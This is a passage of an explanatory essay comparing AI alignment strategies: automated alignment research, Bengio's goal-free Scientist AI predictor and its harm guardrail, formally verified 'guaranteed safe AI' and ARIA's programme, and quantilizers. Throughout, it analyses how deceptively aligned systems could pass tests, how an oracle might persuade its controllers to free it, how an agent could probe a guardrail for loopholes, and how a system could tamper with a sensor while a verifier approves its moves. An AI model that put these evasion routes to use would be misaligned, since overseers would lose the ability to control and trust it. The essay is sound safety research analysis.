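People already knew about all ten problems in Chen and colleagues' experiment and had built tests for them. The automated researchers did well at removing failures that someone could measure. In a transition, learned values would fail in situations that haven't arisen yet, perhaps in ways that involve concepts nobody has. No benchmark tests for such failures, and a deceptively aligned system would do well on existing benchmarks.

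A developer could therefore use automated researchers to bring every known failure close to zero and learn very little about whether the system's values would last. This is the false sense of security that Soares predicts. Chen and colleagues recognise the gap and suggest training a model on the failures of past generations to predict which new failures a more capable system will have. This might work as long as each generation resembles the one before. It would be least reliable at a sharp left turn, since no earlier generation would have gone through one.

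They also expect harder failures to take longer to study. Developers can search through 150 methods when each takes half an hour to test. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for several days, the same search could take years on one machine, so developers would have to test many methods in parallel or guess which ones to try.

Even so, automated work on known failures could help indirectly. It would free people to work on other failures, and it could improve the tools for the harder problem. For instance, automated researchers could train thousands of models with hidden goals and test which interpretability methods find those goals. They could also repeat the shutdown experiments of Cullen and colleagues with many more models and kinds of gamble. Progress on both tasks can be scored, but people would still have to decide how far the results apply to a system above the threshold.

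### When the same systems speed up capabilities

A system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that both involve many of the same tasks, such as writing and debugging complicated code, running experiments and finding good data. Leike admitted in 2022 that a system built for his plan might be very similar to one that sped up AI progress more than alignment. He argued that AI research would probably become automated anyway once models were capable enough, so working on an automated alignment researcher wouldn't change the overall pace.

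Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't let alignment researchers do more work before the threshold. Suppose the threshold is five years away at the present pace. If AI makes all research five times as fast, the threshold arrives after one year, in which alignment researchers do the same five years' worth of work. But people have only one year instead of five to check the results and argue about what to do. If AI made capabilities research five times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, alignment researchers would get only two years' worth of work done.

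Automation may benefit capabilities research more than alignment research. One comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but have to judge alignment by fallible opinion. They can also recover from a failed capabilities experiment and try again. If this is right, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however much effort goes into automating alignment.

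Carlsmith accepts part of this but thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. Flattery and cheating on tests spoil capabilities research too, so companies have a strong commercial reason to get better at checking what their systems produce. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power, as the half-hour training runs show. If the limit on research is chips rather than ideas, alignment could gain more than capabilities from the same amount of AI labour.

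His main reply is that people can choose what the labour is for. Safety researchers only need to be ready to use capable systems for safety when they arrive. They don't have to make the systems arrive sooner, and companies already spend so much on capabilities that outside safety researchers would add little to that work. In the example above, if a company used enough of its AI labour to make alignment research fifteen times as fast, researchers would do fifteen years' worth of work in the remaining year.

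That reply is convincing for an academic or a charity, but less so for a company that would have to take the labour away from its next product while competitors put more into theirs. Carlsmith sees the advantage of saving restraint for the sweet spot, when a pause provides AI labour as well as human labour. But he also sees why people would distrust a company that raced until its systems were almost dangerous and promised to slow down then.

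## Predictors designed to have no goals

Automated alignment researchers are agents, so their own values might fail while they are working out how to make values last. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped pioneer deep learning, wants to build a system that has no goals. It would estimate what is true, and people or ordinary software would decide what to do with the estimates. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), partly to help researchers build more capable systems safely.

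The design fits Yudkowsky's argument that the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad goals. A system that only predicts needs only accurate beliefs, so its safety would depend on the kind of learning he expects to generalize, though it is difficult to make sure that the system only predicts.

### Earlier oracles

Researchers have long discussed oracles, AI systems confined so that they can only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle still affects the world through its answers, and a skilled one might talk its controllers into releasing it. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and at least one answer it could give would get it out. One of the paper's remedies is to let the oracle choose only from a list of answers that people already believe are safe, which limits both the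 harm it can do and how much people can learn from it.

Scientist AI is a proposal to train a system in a way that gives goals no reason to form. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two parts of ordinary training, both of which Scientist AI would do without. Language models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for the effect their answers have on the people judging them.

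### From claims to probabilities

Developers would first sort the training data into claims and facts. If the Flat Earth Society claims on a web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the developers would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. They would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. The system would then have to explain why people make the claims they do, instead of learning to make similar ones.

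The explanations are theories about how the world works, each one in effect a program that specifies how some facts depend on others. Shorter programs start with a higher probability. Evidence then raises or lowers the probability of each theory according to Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory's probability before the data is taken into account is called its prior, and its probability afterward is called its posterior. An ideal system would answer a question by averaging the theories' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. There are far too many theories to do this exactly, so developers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the average.

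A second network, the Explainer, would generate intermediate statements that bear on the question. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close this winter, and the Explainer generates "the cables are corroded". The Predictor puts corrosion at 20%, closure at 70% if the cables are corroded, and closure at 5% if they aren't. The chance of closure is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. If the Predictor gives 40% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong, and training would penalize the inconsistency.

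*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models already have this kind of consistency without special training. Earlier work it cites gives some reason for doubt, since language models' probabilities break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1.

Bengio et al. call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. To make a predictor honest, they require that training never reward it for the effects of people receiving its answers.

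### A guardrail and its bound

A predictor could also be part of a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance of a harm that people had specified, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. If that person expects harm and the others don't, a vote gives the wrong answer. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible. They therefore propose following the most pessimistic theory among those that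 are still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, rank them from most to least probable given the data. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Now choose δ, an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action:

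true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the most pessimistic theory kept is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

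The bound doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution, which is useful because a transition would change the distribution. But the true theory must be on the list, with a prior above zero. The system must also calculate the posterior probabilities exactly, and each theory must imply a probability of harm, so someone must first define harm.

Suppose an agent wants to install a patch on a hospital's computers. Three theories start out equally likely, and the patch passes every test. The guardrail allows at most a 5% chance of harm.

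| Theory | Chance of passing each test | Probability after 10 passes | Probability after 20 passes | Chance of harm if installed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patch is sound | 100% | 71% | 89% | 0.1% |
| It has a minor bug | 90% | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| It has a serious fault | 75% | 4% | 0.3% | 60% |

After ten passes, the average chance of harm is 3%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the patch. The cautious guardrail in this example uses a δ of 10%. Each theory's prior is one third, so α has to be below about 0.033, and we use 0.03. The serious fault still has a probability of 4%, so the guardrail keeps that theory and blocks the patch. After twenty passes, it drops the theory. The highest chance of harm under any remaining theory is then 2%, for the minor bug, so the guardrail allows the patch.

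Under another theory, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the patch contains a harmful back door that stays shut during tests. Passing tests is no evidence against this theory, just as good behaviour in tests is no evidence against deceptive alignment. With α at 0.03, the guardrail leaves this theory out, and the bound gives no protection if the theory is true. Covering it would require an α below 0.0001, but then the guardrail would block the patch no matter how many tests it passed.

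A similar trick can help when one theory judges harm by what actually happens and another by what the instruments record. The two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the instruments, so a small enough α keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt.

### What anyone has built

The 2024 paper tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent had to learn which levers paid well, but the machine exploded and ended the game if a payout was too high. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasted up to 25 moves, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

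The cautious guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it blocked almost nothing and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, so the extra caution had no clear advantage.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory permitted many deaths when its limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI instead measures how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it, but it still needs a separate assumption that the total risk over a whole deployment stays acceptable.

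The game had only 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to go through one by one. Scientist AI would need to approximate the same calculation for theories of the whole world. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

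By late 2026, the case for the design still consisted mostly of argument. LawZero's main result was the formal safety case in the 2026 paper, which reports no experiments and sets requirements for sorting the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

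### A goal inside the predictor

Gradient descent might produce a network that pursues a goal even if developers reward it only for accurate predictions. Such a network could answer nearly every question correctly and understate danger only when that served its goal, which would be deceptive alignment.

Bengio and colleagues reply with a counting argument. They consider harms that would require a predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Sort all the networks that random initialization could produce by their training error, and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of error. Let C be the most that training could multiply that share. Then:

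chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for bringing about any outcome, harmful or not. They expect R to be small because a predictor can be wrong in so many ways, and hardly any of them would form a plan.

In the paper's example, a catastrophe occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper notes that this figure is only illustrative and that its theorem doesn't assume independence.

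But if the objection is right, the errors are not independent. A single internal goal could cause all 10,000 of them, and then R would be roughly the share of predictors that have such a goal, which nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

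The Explainer adds some protection. It has to put the reasons for a prediction into words, and the Predictor's own probabilities have to support each step, so a misleading explanation would tend to create inconsistencies that training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check would miss beliefs that are never put into words, and some of Claude's processing does bypass the part of the network that researchers can read as words. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie.

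### Learning what harm means

Even if the predictor has no hidden goal, the guardrail depends on it having learned the right concept of harm. It might learn to predict what people would call harmful instead of what is harmful, since most of its training data consists of things people have said. The reporter that ELK researchers want to train could fail in the same way.

To separate the two, developers would make the Explainer consider whether a claim is true whenever it tries to explain why somebody made it. One fact about a chemical can account for thousands of statements in many languages, which is a simpler theory than a separate explanation for each statement. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an assumption that needs testing. It is plausible for chemistry, where there are also measurements, but less clearly right for harm, which people can't measure with an instrument and often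 disagree about.

An ontology shift would make this worse. One proposed answer is that an honest predictor should keep several interpretations of "harm" open and treat its uncertainty among them as a reason for caution. That would help if one of them was close to what people meant. The accuracy results also concern the limit of unlimited computation, and a trained predictor could still be overconfident on rare questions. During a transition, many of the important questions would be new.

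The design still depends on learning. The system doesn't need to have learned good values, but its estimates of harm do need to generalize. Relying on those estimates seems safer than relying on learned values if beliefs do generalize further than goals, though beliefs about harm are among those that observation corrects least directly.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it publishes 98%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 98% of the time. Each forecast matches the failure rate it produces, but the average squared error is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and only 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. A system that learned from its errors in the real world would therefore learn to publish the 98% forecast, which would make the bank much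 more likely to fail.

Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its answers never feed back into the same training run. The predictor also learns to predict what would happen if people received a particular forecast. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast that would remain correct after publication. If it finds several, it chooses among them using rules that people wrote and can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this leaves the choice between such forecasts to the software, and proposes reporting a set of them instead.

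That reply works for a single training run, but developers also have to be careful between runs. They can add what happened after deployment to the next dataset as ordinary records, but they must not run two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, since that would favour a version whose forecasts cause the bank failures they predict. A company that chose between models by how well they did with customers would break the same rule.

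The 2026 paper also defines neutrality mathematically. If we swap two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, a neutral predictor's answers should swap too. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects the odds. A neutral predictor can't steer the point towards a spot on the right, because the swap would require an equal pull towards the matching spot on the left. It could still steer the point to the centre, because the swap leaves the centre in place. Developers also can't easily test for neutrality by watching how a predictor behaves.

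### Asking the predictor what to do next

A user could ask a predictor which of five actions is most likely to make them rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without the user. The predictor would still have no goal, but the program and predictor together would be an agent.

Proponents accept this. They want any agency to be in code that people can read, with a guardrail checking each step, so that nobody has to guess the goal. That is an advantage over an agent whose goals came from training. But LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor, though LawZero is now working on such agents.

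This gap matters because of Byrnes's learning loop. A good predictor would be excellent at selecting ideas, so a program could generate ideas, use the predictor to choose among them, and build on the ones chosen. The combined system might then go through a transition even though the predictor's weights never changed. The system's written goal could still be a poor proxy for what people wanted, and more capable search would make that mismatch worse.

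The agent would also, in effect, be searching for mistakes in the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The 2024 paper lists this kind of loophole among its open problems.

### Whether it could keep up with agents

Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. That may be true for some scientific questions, but companies want systems that do whole jobs, and a predictor that only answers questions will often be less useful to them. TRT World quotes him as saying that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A predictor that became less capable than the agents would therefore lose its value as a guardrail, and it would also lose customers.

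He replies that the method needn't be much more expensive. He told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in an interview that it only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. The 2026 paper adds that a good Scientist AI could in principle use the same data and computing power as a language model to reproduce all its predictions, but says engineers have yet to verify this. The safest version couldn't start from an existing language model, so someone would have to pay for the whole training run.

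LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method at small scale and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund a full-sized version. Agents will keep improving in the meantime. Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Limits on who may build agents would give LawZero much more time. Without them, someone would have to persuade the developers of the most capable agents to put a guardrail on them.

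### Timing, assumptions and warning signs

Developers would train the predictor before the transition, and the guardrail would keep checking actions during it.

The proposal is also unusually explicit about what must remain true as capabilities grow. Estimates of harm must stay accurate in new situations, predictors with hidden goals must be rare, and the code around the predictor must pursue something acceptable. Researchers can study these assumptions separately, but they haven't yet established any of them for a system near the threshold.

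People might not notice if a predictor began to underestimate danger. It would give low probabilities of harm with sensible explanations, just as it would if the danger really were low.

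## Formal guarantees and limited optimization

A mathematical proof is easier to trust than a predictor's estimate of harm, because someone else can check it. If developers could prove that a system's outputs will keep the world within safe limits, the proof would hold whatever the system valued. Developers could also limit how hard a system optimizes, so that it rarely does anything much worse than a trusted person would. Restricting and monitoring a system from outside can also lower the risk, as long as the system can't get around the restrictions.

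### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals, which includes Bengio's guardrail, for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
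- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Testing covers only the cases somebody tries, and a deceptively aligned system would pass the tests, but a proof covers every case in the formal model. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network trained to add and wrote ordinary code for the method the network had learned. The researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that never came up in training, so distribution shift can't affect the code the way it affected the CoinRun agent.

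Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. So developers could let a system they don't trust search for the proof. A more capable system would find more proofs, but a correct checker would still reject any false ones.

### A water tank from start to finish

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a town's water tank. In the world model, the tank's level changes each minute by the inflow minus the town's use. The inflow can range from 0 to 10 units, and the town uses between 2 and 6. The model doesn't predict how much people will use within that range, so the proof has to hold for any usage in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using ranges like this for human behaviour, which is too complicated to model precisely.

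The specification is that the level must always stay between 10 and 90 units.

Let L be the current level and u the inflow the system proposes. After a minute, the level will be at least L + u − 6 and at most L + u − 2. Both are within the limits when:

16 − L ≤ u ≤ 92 − L

The verifier checks this before every move. If the proposal fails, a backup rule takes over for that minute, setting the inflow to 6 if the level is below 50 and closing the valve otherwise. The backup is always safe because the level stays the same or rises by up to 4 when it starts below 50, and falls by 2 to 6 otherwise. So if the tank starts a minute within the limits, it ends within them, and by induction it stays there forever.

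If the level is 88 and the system proposes an inflow of 5, the tank could reach 91. The verifier rejects the proposal and closes the valve, and the level ends up between 82 and 86. The proof doesn't depend on the system's goals, so it holds whether the system made a poor estimate or was trying to flood the town.

Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 9 units a minute. At a level of 11, the verifier allows an inflow of 5, and the tank drops to 7. The proof is correct, but it relies on a model in which the town never uses more than 6 units, the sensor reports the true level, and the system acts only through the valve. A system able to break into the sensor could flood the town while the verifier approved every move.

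### Where the difficulty goes

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof covers only the modelled world, so the hard part becomes getting the model and the specification right. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, developers couldn't get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about a system in the real world. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says one group of proposals requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety among its research areas, acknowledges that sound world models are still hard to build.

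This has already caused trouble in much simpler systems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware it ran on, which the proofs didn't cover.

Specifications have a similar problem, since "harmless advice" is harder to define precisely than "between 10 and 90 units." Developers could use a measurable proxy instead, but a system might then satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This reduces optimization pressure on the proxy, but the proxy could still misrepresent the goal.

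Proponents of formal guarantees answer that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them openly, so people can inspect them. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan with a perfect proof covering 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. But a system that searches hard for plans that pass the check may choose plans for which the model is wrong, just as searching hard for high scores finds large errors in the scoring. The 90% guarantee therefore requires the 1 in 10,000 limit to hold for the plans the system picks.

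Inspection works well for the tank, because an engineer could read the model in a minute and ask about burst pipes. Inspecting a model of the world economy would be much harder, partly because missing statements are harder to notice than wrong ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, then accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in concepts people can't read. Their own scale places a black-box simulator just above no world model.

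People are probably the hardest part to model. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the approach is meant for systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone would model psychology soundly enough to guarantee safety from such systems. In the tank example, a generous range of human behavior was enough because people only used water. If a system talks to people, a range that includes everything they might be persuaded to do would include disasters, and hardly any output would pass. Guarantees therefore look most promising for systems that affect the world through a few narrow channels.

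### ARIA's programme changes direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let powerful systems act in the world only with a checkable guarantee. ARIA hoped a working gatekeeper would persuade other countries to require one.

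*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications. ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* projects gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of areas they might cover. The list also includes 22 projects on the underlying theory, most of them about languages for writing world models and specifications.

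That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon provide most of the abilities the money was meant to buy, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

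In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this assumption had proved wrong. The projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. The cybersecurity call is still open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline.

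Ammann gives the other reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. International agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. That is reasonable, but it makes the programme less relevant to a transition. Verified software would make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into computer systems. It wouldn't prevent other kinds of harm, and nobody would have to provide a guarantee for the AI itself.

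The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA has not yet reported a gatekeeper running a real power grid or clinical trial. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### What better provers change

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of expert labour. An earlier American programme had shown that the effort could be worthwhile. According to Ammann, its verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work needed for a proof scaled poorly with the size of the software.

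AI systems have since become much better at formal mathematics. Ammann's reading list includes a *Nature* paper from November 2025 about a system that wrote formal proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiads. If such skills carry over to software, people could verify far larger programs. Training on proofs also has an advantage over training on software tests, as Dalrymple told ARIA, because a program can pass tests by cheating, while a proof has to cover every case.

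Making proofs easier to produce could help enforce a capability cap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably work only in a given place or that someone can switch off remotely, and data centres that provably comply with limits on computing.

However, a better prover doesn't fix a wrong specification. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a tank never loses water overall and writes "inflow − outflow ≥ 0" in Lean, a language for formal proofs. If both quantities are natural numbers, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is always true and a prover would prove it even for a tank that was losing water.

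A contradiction in the model is worse, because it makes anything provable, including that the tank is safe. For example, one file might state that the town always uses at least 2 units and another that it uses none at night. A stronger prover is more likely to find the contradiction and use it, since that may be the shortest route to a proof. Before relying on the model, developers can check for contradictions by running the prover on an absurd statement. A proof would show that the model is broken, but failure to find one wouldn't show that the model is consistent or that it describes the world correctly.

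Mathematicians mostly agree on their definitions before they start proving things, but nobody has comparable definitions for what a powerful AI system should leave alone. AI could draft them, though people would have to check the drafts, with the same risk of shared blind spots as in automated alignment research. Ammann lists as an open question how well alignment methods will keep generalizing as capabilities advance, since the answer affects how much the programme can rely on AI help.

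### Choosing from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit optimization without defining harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it, and her *Quantilizers* followed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a careful person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random according to the original weights, whereas a maximizer takes the action with the highest score.

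MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market if that paid best. A careful trader would hardly ever crash the market, so a quantilizer would hardly ever do it either.

To see how strong this protection is, let D(a) be the probability that the trusted distribution gives to action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. Every other action gets 0, and an action on the borderline may get something in between. So for every action:

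Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, which may be hidden from the system but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ trusted distribution's expected cost / q

Suppose the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each choice, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance is then at most 100 times higher, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit when every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%.

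The risk adds up over many choices. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Over 1,000 choices, the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore at most 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10%, compared with at most 0.1% for the trusted person.

| Fraction kept, q | Highest risk per choice | Highest risk over 1,000 choices |
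| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitates the person) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 100%, so no guarantee |

These totals assume that the person's risk would be one in a million in every situation the quantilizer reaches. That assumption can fail because earlier choices affect later situations. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if someone takes a certain unusual action twice in a row, and the person takes it once in 1,000 choices. The person's risk over two choices is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take the action a tenth of the time, which makes its risk one in a hundred, or 10,000 times the person's. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing both actions together as a single plan would bring the limit back to 100 times the person's risk, but the system would then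 select only once.

### Why more search doesn't weaken the bound

More search can make a maximizer more dangerous, but the quantilizer's bound depends only on q and the trusted distribution. Better search can change which actions are in the top 1%, but the bound already allows for all the worst actions being there. It would hold even if a system with terrible values had chosen the scores. Thornley's agents have to learn to be neutral about shutdown, whereas the quantilizer's limit is part of its procedure for choosing actions.

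The bound is also stricter than the chatbot-training penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied, which can let through rare outputs with extreme scores. A quantilizer limits the probability of each output separately. If the trusted distribution produces an output once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in ten million.

The same limit applies to good actions. If a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a cure for a disease, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten billion. A quantilizer can routinely match a person's best work, but it is unlikely to do things a person would almost never do. Developers who want more would have to lower q and accept more risk, or go back to maximizing. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* emphasises Taylor's theorem that no better tradeoff is possible if all you know about the hidden cost is that the trusted behaviour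 keeps it low on average.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines scores that also leave out something good. Careful people often do useful things that no one thought to reward, such as checking a dose twice. A quantilizer may drop these habits because they earn no points. If the habits' value has no upper limit, the quantilizer loses its performance guarantee.

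He also tried the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel. Agents that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of people on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

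### When the trusted distribution is learned

Nobody has a complete list of what a careful person might do and how likely each action is, so developers would train a network to imitate people and sample from it. The bound then applies to the network's behaviour, and any error in the imitation also gets divided by q.

Suppose the network's imitation never gets the probability of any group of actions wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophic actions could still have a probability of about 0.1% instead of one in a million. With q = 0.01, the highest possible risk rises to about 10% for a single choice. Testing is unlikely to confirm that the risk is below one in a million, since 95% confidence would take about 3 million trials without a catastrophe. In unfamiliar situations the imitation may also get worse, or reflect a goal the network picked up in training, and the method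 would then depend on learned values again.

What counts as normal human behaviour can change too. Any limited optimizer might meet its target by building an unlimited one. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. In 2015, handing a task to a powerful AI agent would have been bizarre. People now do it routinely, so a distribution based on their current behaviour would include it.

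The bound also applies only if the system chooses in the way described. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests a simple version that is almost as good, in which the system draws N actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best. With 100 draws, the chance that any of them is catastrophic is at most 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand, as before. This limit still holds if a more capable system scores the actions, but not if that system also proposes them or can alter the list. Nor does it hold if developers train a second network to copy the quantilizer's choices because it runs faster. The copy might match in every test and still behave differently after a distribution shift. Carey notes that even his small experiments only approximated the real procedure, so they could do worse than the theoretical guarantee.

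Formal verification could establish that a sampler, which is a short program, draws from the network it was given and chooses by the stated rule. But there is no such proof that the network acts like a careful person.

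## Why researchers disagree about which strategies would survive

There is no proof that an imitator acts like a careful person, and this would worry some researchers much more than others. Those who expect trained dispositions to carry over to new situations can treat it as a small remaining risk, but those who expect the dispositions to fail will think the quantilizer still has the original problem.

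Yudkowsky and Soares sharpened such disputes with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Several reviewers accept that the danger is serious but reject the book's certainty. It can be hard to tell which step of the argument they reject, partly because the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises, as Collier complains in *More Was Possible*.

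The table lists six questions on which researchers disagree and the ranking of strategies that each answer implies. These rankings follow from how the strategies work and don't come from any one researcher.

| Question | Answer | Strategies that rank higher | Strategies that rank lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How do capabilities grow? | In a jump | Capability caps with a wide margin | Automated alignment research, interpretability tools updated in small steps |
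| | Steadily | Automated alignment research, repeated retraining, updated interpretability tools | Very low caps |
| Where do new abilities come from? | Training that also shapes values | Training for good values or corrigibility | Limits on what a trained system may do |
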